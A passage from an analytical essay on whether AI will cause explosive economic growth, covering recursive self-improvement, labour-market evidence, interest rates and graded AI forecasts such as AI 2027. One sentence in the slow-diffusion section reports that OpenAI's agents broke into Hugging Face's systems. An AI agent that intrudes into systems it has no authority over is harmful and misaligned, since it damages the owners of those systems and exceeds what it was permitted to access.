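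Erdil and Besiroglu express this with the equation *Y* = *A* × *K*^β, where *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology and *K* is the stock of machines, including the AI systems that replace workers. A 1% increase in *K* raises output by β%. Ideas get harder to find, and one estimate for the American economy implies that 1% more research effort eventually improves technology by only about 0.32%. If machines and research effort both rise by 1%, output rises by about (β + 0.32)%. When that is more than 1%, the economy can pay for an even larger increase next time, and growth accelerates. This requires β to be above 0.68. It should be close to 1, because we would expect doubling every factory and the AI systems running it to roughly double the factories' output.

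They also ask whether growth could become explosive without any new ideas, just because companies could manufacture workers. By their estimate of the human brain's computing power, an AI that matched one worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. Growth would then exceed 30% a year if people saved and invested at least 20% of their income, as many countries do. But that estimate of computing power could easily be ten times too low, in which case the AI would cost $150,000 and the same formula would require people to save everything they earned. Falling hardware prices would eventually make up the difference, in a little over eight years if they halve every two and a half years.

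Growth at 30% a year for fifty years would multiply output by about 500,000, so explosive growth, if it happens, will probably end when land, energy or something else runs short. Davidson lists the objection that no sector of the economy shows explosive growth yet. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation is plausible too. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They admit that they are applying their models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

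### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They argue that how quickly people and organisations change limits the speed of the later stages.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factories once ran on one large steam engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the floor around the flow of work and trained people differently, which took nearly forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect caution to slow AI down where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples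 is Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which looked excellent in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outsiders checked it in a hospital.

The philosopher Max More made a related argument in the 1998 debate about Vinge's Singularity. Even if superintelligence arrived, he expected a "Surge" instead of a Singularity, because the new minds, however fast they could think, would have to work through people, companies and governments that moved at their own pace.

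These arguments are strong for hospitals and power grids, but weaker elsewhere. Factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild their factories to use electricity, but a software company can start using a better model the day it comes out. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from firms that haven't. And AI might help firms reorganise, which electricity didn't.

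A more serious limitation is that slow diffusion delays only the effects that need people's cooperation. Trials, regulators, doctors and insurers can each delay a cure, but a cyberattack doesn't have to go through any of them. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without needing Hugging Face to adopt them first. If AI's benefits usually depend on more institutions than its harms do, slow diffusion would delay the benefits more.

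### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that each year AI companies can run about 25 times as many copies of a model of a given ability as the year before, because running it becomes about ten times cheaper and the companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power. This growth hardly affects the total amount of research as long as AI does only a small share of it. But if AI comes to do as much research as all humans together and the trend continues, then a year later AI will do about 25 units of research for every unit that humans do, and the total will have risen from 2 units to about 26.

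Thirteen times the research effort does not necessarily bring thirteen times the progress. Making a century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up. If discoveries have to follow one another, Amdahl's law implies that steps AI cannot shorten must account for at most 10% of the time discoveries now take. Some of mathematics may meet this condition. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics, would speed up less.

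The claim is about technology, but it comes close to predicting explosive growth. A century of 3% growth multiplies output by about 19, and growing that much in ten years requires 34% a year. Output would keep up with technology only if people also adopted new inventions ten times as fast.

Their picture of ordinary life in such a decade is the most useful part of their argument. If everything had sped up tenfold from 1925, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. But human thought would not speed up, so they suggest imagining that the last century's inventions arrived when they did while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have to make the same decisions about nuclear weapons with a tenth of the time to think. In this picture, slow institutions are a reason to fear that governments will fail to keep up with AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor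 see them mainly as a brake on it.

### Does AI research already speed itself up?

Much depends on whether AI can accelerate its own development. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but some use the term for any contribution AI makes to AI research, which has existed for years, and others only for fully autonomous research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask more precisely whether AI's progress would still speed up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call such a speed-up self-sustaining acceleration.

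They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their data, one more point on the index requires algorithms about 15% more efficient, meaning they need that much less computing power for the same result. In recent years, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled annually, which suggests that another 15% of efficiency takes about 15% more research effort to keep progress at the same rate. So the loop sustains itself only if a model one point better raises research effort by more than 15%.

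The evidence on this last quantity is poor. Engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8. Each point then corresponds to a gain of about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the threshold. They think the engineers' figure is probably too high, so the true gain per point may be even lower.

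That is reassuring about the whole period, but less so about its end. Suppose that each of the first eight points raised productivity by 3% and each of the last eight by 15%. The total gain would still be a little under fourfold, but the loop would already have reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return is probably rising. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used for coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

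An acceleration might also stop soon after it begins. If two processes each use half of a training run's computing power and AI reduces one's share to almost nothing, the run still needs about half the original computing power, and further improvement to that process can save little more. Experiments could also slow research, since researchers often have to wait for chips to test a new idea. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this kind of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding more agents and computing power also adds more repetition and waste.

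In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include a second loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In one simulation, they automate all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Infinite growth is impossible, so the result is best read as a sign that the model's assumptions would fail by then. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, but much of their disagreement with defenders of slow diffusion is about whether it will.

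AI research could also accelerate without much effect on people outside the field. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI can practise the narrow ones on problems with quick, automatic checks. It might therefore become superhuman at improving AI, as measured by those checks, while progressing slowly in fields where success is harder to judge.

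### What researchers have measured so far

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to an August 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. If it kept rising at that rate, six percentage points a year, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years. A firm that drafts one email with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts, so the share is a poor measure of how much work AI does. The Bureau also used to ask only about AI used in producing goods or services, and the share jumped when it broadened the question. Joining the two series would make that change in wording look like a burst of adoption.

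Using AI doesn't quickly raise a firm's output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer jobs. They would probably have noticed a transformation, though they may be bad at noticing small effects.

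The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. If both figures described the same projects and only the coding had become faster, Amdahl's law would imply that coding had been about 36% of the work of producing a release, with the rest going to things like design, review and testing. Much of the extra code may also not have been worth releasing. In either case, someone who measured AI's effect by lines of code would have greatly overestimated what reached the public.

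Official output figures can also miss benefits. Cunningham and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers asked people how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots. The answers suggest that chatbots are worth much more to their users than AI companies earn from them. A free answer to a medical question may matter a great deal to the person who asked but add almost nothing to gross world product.

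The best-known evidence of harm concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. They compared occupations such as programming and customer service, in which AI can do many of the tasks, with occupations in which it can do few. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed since companies began to adopt generative AI. The comparison controlled for changes that affected a whole firm, so trouble at firms with many programmers does not explain the gap. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. In an August 2026 update, the researchers put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement of workers.

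The employment gap between exposed and less exposed jobs can be larger or smaller than the fall in exposed jobs. If employment in less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, a gap of 19% would mean that employment in exposed jobs had dropped by about 11%.

It is also hard to show that AI caused the gap. Lambert and Schindler attribute the pattern to remote work. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, so they are also the easiest to do from home. Employers might be less willing to hire beginners whom they would have to train over video calls, which would hurt the young more than the experienced even without AI. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, just before companies began to adopt generative AI, and technology companies ended their heavy pandemic hiring.

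We can separate these explanations by looking at jobs that are either exposed to AI or remote, but not both. Remote work would be a poor explanation if young people lost ground in exposed jobs that require them to be on site, and AI would be a poor explanation if they lost ground in remote jobs that AI can't do. There may not be enough jobs of either kind to give a clear answer. Wu also looked for an effect of AI on employment and found none. This could mean that there is no effect or that the data are too noisy to show it, and an effect limited to one age group in a few occupations is easy to miss in a wider average.

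Even with monthly records for millions of workers, economists still disagree about whether AI has cost young Americans jobs, some four years after ChatGPT came out. It is clearer that none of these measurements looks like a society in the middle of an industrial revolution. But a similar survey of factory owners a few years after they installed their first electric motors might not have shown one either.

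### Waiting for effects

People who distrust theories about superintelligence sometimes propose to wait and respond to the effects that AI actually has. This works when the effects grow slowly. Suppose it takes a year to notice a harm and be reasonably sure of its cause, and another year to respond. In those two years, a harm that doubles every five years would grow by about a third, while one that doubles every four months would grow 64-fold.

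The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt useless or harmful measures, but if they wait, they may leave people unprotected. More research makes the dilemma less severe but can't remove it, because some of the evidence would be the harm that governments are trying to prevent.

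Waiting also assumes that small effects will come before large ones. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that radical changes could arrive without smaller ones to serve as warning signs. But treating every narrow change as the start of a revolution would raise many false alarms. Nuclear weapons, for example, transformed war but didn't go on to transform everything else.

A dangerous change could begin before anything looks unusual. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations of AI, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. With a value of 0.9, an improvement of 1 point leads to a further gain of 0.73 points after three generations, compared with 1.33 points for a value of 1.1. These gains would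 be hard to tell apart in noisy data, but after thirty generations they are 0.04 and 17 points. The paper adds that progress can also be rapid without amplifying itself, for instance because companies keep buying more chips, so fast progress alone doesn't show that the number is above 1.

People could hide the early stages as well. If a company used its best model only for its own research, few people outside would be affected and national statistics would show little. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish figures from earlier in the chain, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. These would be a more useful warning than employment figures, but outsiders would have to trust the companies or audit them.

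### What interest rates could reveal

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using interest rates as a signal that doesn't depend on companies' honesty. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, they argue that if investors expected AI to transform the world, interest rates after inflation would rise well before it happened. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon, and when fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

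A simple model shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose people prefer money this year to money next year by 1%, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If everyone is sure that the economy will grow by 2%, the one-year interest rate is about 3%. If they think there is a 10% chance of 30% growth, the rate rises to 5.3%. If they instead think there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead before the loan is due, it rises to 14.5%.

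Chow and colleagues found that, across countries, long-term interest rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. When they first published the argument in 2023, these rates were low, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades. Forecasters can check these rates every day, and anyone who is sure the market is wrong can bet against it.

Such a bet is less attractive than it sounds, because people who expect extinction have little use for the winnings and people who expect enormous wealth for all may not need them. Investors may also not have thought much about superintelligence. Some people who take AI seriously may save more because they fear for their jobs, which pushes rates down. Rates also respond to much else, including government borrowing and the money that companies need for data centres, so a rise would prompt the same questions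 about its cause as the fall in young people's employment.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a later study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, looked at American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. The fall is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that investors had come to expect slower growth in consumption or that they now thought abundance or extinction less likely.

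## How forecasts of AI progress and its effects have fared

Bond yields are hard to interpret because nobody knows what investors had in mind. Surveys avoid this problem because forecasters give a number and a date, which anyone can check later. Enough of those dates passed in 2025 and 2026 to provide a small record. We can learn a fair amount from it about how well people forecast AI's capabilities, but much less about how well they forecast its effects on people's lives.

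### Benchmarks, horizons and mathematics

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late 2025 survey about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

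The mistake looks smaller if we count problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15, and a score of 14% means about two. One reader pointed out that earlier models had solved three between them, although none had solved more than one. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those AI had already solved.

The panel also underestimated METR's 80% task horizon, the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

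To grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, the horizon would have had to double about every seven months. That is close to METR's estimate of the long-run trend since 2019, but progress had been faster since 2024. A doubling every four months would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, predicted six hours. Todd (2026) explains his own earlier mistakes in much the same way in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He writes that he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends.

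Forecasters did worst on mathematics. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours the experts' forecast by a factor of 3.7, the ratio of the two probabilities, but one surprise doesn't prove that either group was badly calibrated.

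A harder test is to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, of which people had solved one. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of that kind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which mathematicians have not yet validated. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have since proved another, the Riemann Hypothesis, in Lean. If either proof holds up, most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were wrong by decades.

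### Forecasts that were too fast

People who already expected rapid progress did better. The AI Digest, a website about AI, asked 421 people to forecast 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | At time of forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
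|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, and the one that was too high may have missed partly because of flaws in the benchmark. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores on SWE-bench Verified down to about 80%. But in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a system that solved everything properly might have scored only about 84%.

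Other forecasts were too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and Aidan McLau's 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem that year. McLau's date was wrong, but if the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, he was much closer than the researchers who predicted 2054.

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the predicted date for "weakly general AI" has moved later, and was August 2028 as of July 2026. The question requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including one on an old video game. The date may have slipped partly because developers have little reason to attempt that exact combination.

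### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. They included many numbers so that they could check the story against events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the pace in the story.

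If the rest of the story also unfolds at 65% of its original pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would start around December 2027 and end in mid-2029. In the story, the takeoff lasts all of 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, those 21 months become 32. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so they estimate mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead.

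The 65% is an average across areas that progressed at very different speeds. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story, while AI's contribution to AI research fell well behind. METR's 80% horizon was either on pace or at two-thirds of it, because the authors' published graph contained an error and didn't match their model. The average rises to 75% if every prediction counts equally, but seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first. They graded their own predictions, but published the spreadsheet.

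The forecasters' expectations about the future have changed considerably more than the grade. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's earlier model had. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already treated Kokotajlo's longer timelines as an admission of defeat and said that the scenario had never rested on sound analysis. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then made Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, moving it from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

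A later update shortened the timelines slightly, and the AI Futures Project said better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident. In November the group shortened them again after METR's report on progress inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks the direction is right but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at less than 50%, "but not so far under 50%."

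Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they get new evidence, so a revision isn't a sign of failure. If anyone could predict the direction of the next revision, the forecaster should already have made it. But a median that moves by more than a year in three months is a poor basis for a plan that depends on the date being right.

The evidence also depends on which tasks people measure. Naam argues that the length of real research tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied. If he is right, *AI 2027* may be predicting benchmark results quite well while progress on the work that was supposed to produce the takeoff falls further behind its forecast.

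### Forecasts of effects

Few dated forecasts of AI's effects on people have come due. Most of those that have concern money or opinion, not how people live.

The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them a starting figure that was several months old. Epoch AI estimates that even with an up-to-date figure, forecasters who extrapolated growth of two to three times a year would have reached at most $19.2 billion. As a group, the forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

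They also forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. All three rose. We can score such forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no:

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²)/3 ≈ 0.26

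Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and lower scores are better. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, and a fourth, on persuasion, was lost when OpenAI dropped that category. But the same people had predicted benchmark results very well.

The panel's forecasts of AI at work were closer. Todd reports that most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. According to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, they expect 18% by 2030, which would require growth of about 26% a year from the 2025 figure. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd says there hasn't been one. They deserve some credit, though someone who thought AI was useless would have made the same prediction.

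Bold forecasts of AI's effects have done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions whose deadlines have passed. The only success was the Olympiad gold medal, which is a capability rather than an effect. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent claims, so its 20% success rate doesn't describe forecasters in general. Some of the failed predictions may have been wrong only about timing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Anthropic says its own models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026.

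It will take years to find out whether the Institute's longer economic forecasts are right. At the 15 largest technology companies, about 7% of new hires have a year's experience or less, down from 15% in 2023. The median expert expects the share to stay near 7% until 2040. The median expert also expects the world's largest data centres to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024.

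One of the panel's questions is close to a question about transformative AI. It uses a scale on which electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. On average, experts give a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Over nine months, the experts' average expected level rose by 0.2 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. In 2040, somebody will have to judge whether AI has been more like electricity or agriculture, because no official statistic will settle it.

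### Vinge's window

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That forecast could still prove correct. He also said that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create it. That deadline passed in 2023, but we can't say whether he was right, because nobody can be sure the means exist until someone uses them.

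If Vinge's "surprised" meant a 5% chance before 2005 and a 5% chance after 2030, with the rest spread evenly over the 26 years between, the four years from 2027 to 2030 would hold about 14%. Someone who held those beliefs and learned only that superintelligence had not arrived by the end of 2026 would then put the chance of it arriving by the end of 2030 at 14/(14 + 5), or about 73%. If the chance after 2030 were 20% instead of 5%, the answer would fall to about 37%. Even after 33 years, the forecast depends mostly on how firmly Vinge ruled out a late arrival, which he never quantified.

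He expected "true technological unemployment" as the Singularity approached, with productive work done by an ever smaller elite. He did not say when this would happen or how much unemployment to expect, either. The fall in hiring of beginners fits his description, but economists dispute its cause, and nothing like mass unemployment has appeared. A defender could say that the unemployment will come just before the Singularity, but that would make it hard to use as a warning.

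Vinge also predicted that if no Singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it. Processor clock speeds did level off around 2005, which could have been taken as evidence against a Singularity. But manufacturers then put more processors on each chip, and the computing power available for AI kept growing. In autumn 2026 the newsletter Telling the Future, whose author competes in forecasting tournaments, reviewed Vinge's thirty-year forecast and left open whether we are approaching a singularity.

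### Forecasting a period that nobody can see into

Most forecasters who expect a future period to be unpredictable still make forecasts about it. The simplest approach is to give a wide range, as the Institute's panel did in forecasting when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical job, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

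If these numbers were one person's view, the chance of agreement would be 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065. They therefore don't show that experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050. The chance would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, which is around 2057 if we draw a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 forecasts.

However, these numbers are medians across a group of experts, and multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the experts' own products. Suppose three experts give chances of 40%, 80% and 90% that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, chances of 50%, 30% and 90% that it arrives by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which again multiply to 40%. But the experts' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 20%, 24% and 81%, with a median of 24%. This matters in practice because Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between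 experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

Predicting what a panel will agree on also differs from predicting what will happen. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would say that slow, moderate or rapid progress had occurred. An expert who answered 23% for rapid progress might have been certain that progress would be moderate and that 23% of the panel would still call it rapid. Some reports still describe the answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The Institute revised its wording after readers objected, according to the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*.

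The AI Futures Project expects its uncertainty about when an automated coder will arrive to shrink, on average, over a year. But it says the uncertainty could grow if progress is slower than expected, because the remaining probability would then spread over more years.

Conditional forecasts split the problem into parts. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and what would happen to society, given various hypothetical test results. Such forecasts are useful when people agree about the tests but not about what would follow. But we can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 5% chance, we will never be able to score about 19 in 20 of the forecasts.

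People can also mistake a conditional forecast for advice. A catastrophe might be more likely in futures where governments impose emergency limits on AI, simply because governments impose them when things look dangerous. That wouldn't mean the limits cause catastrophes.

A scenario such as *AI 2027* specifies every step. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vaguer statements are more likely to be true. If a story makes 20 independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being right, the whole story has a 12% chance. He still thinks the detail is worth having because it gives people specific hypotheses to check. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the scenario's dates were its authors' single most likely dates, and that their median dates were later.

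Kokotajlo and Lifland call themselves "highly uncertain" about the whole story, and the team says on the scenario's website that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. From 2027 the effects of AI start to compound, and there are fewer trends to extrapolate. The team compares predicting superhuman AI to predicting a third world war, and thinks both are worth attempting as preparation. It also wrote two endings, one in which people slow down and one in which they race. The story is as detailed after the first superhuman systems as before, so a reader who skips the caveats can't tell where the authors' confidence drops.

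In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast that he chose to end in 2026. Astral Codex Ten judges it remarkably accurate, with some exceptions, such as a wave of AI propaganda that didn't arrive. He didn't publish the sequel he had promised, and continued the story only in *AI 2027*. Ending a forecast at a stated milestone protects the forecaster's record but leaves out the years readers most want to know about.

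### Does the skill carry over?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that took months to settle. They predicted events 300 days ahead well, but 2050 is nearly 30 times as far away, and nobody has tested forecasters that far ahead on a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

Researchers can study whether skill carries over from one kind of question to another by giving AI forecasters thousands of questions of different kinds. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. People may not have the same weakness, but the result shows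 that a forecaster can be good at one kind of question and much worse at another that looks similar.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast policymakers see, a probability of human extinction from AI doesn't come from a validated model or method. That criticism is fair, but policymakers still have to judge the risk, since a government that ignores such estimates is also acting on a guess.

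The record of misses is weaker evidence than it seems. If forecasters underestimated progress in coding, mathematics and task horizons because they all failed to notice the same change of pace in 2024, the three misses reflect a single mistake. Some forecasters, including Todd, have since corrected it and could now overestimate progress if it slows.

In the 2025 survey, forecasters who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so the scores do little to settle which group is right. Epoch AI notes that two people can agree about next year's benchmarks and still disagree by decades about what the benchmarks mean. No forecast about a superintelligence has yet been checked against an outcome, so forecasters have no track record on that question.
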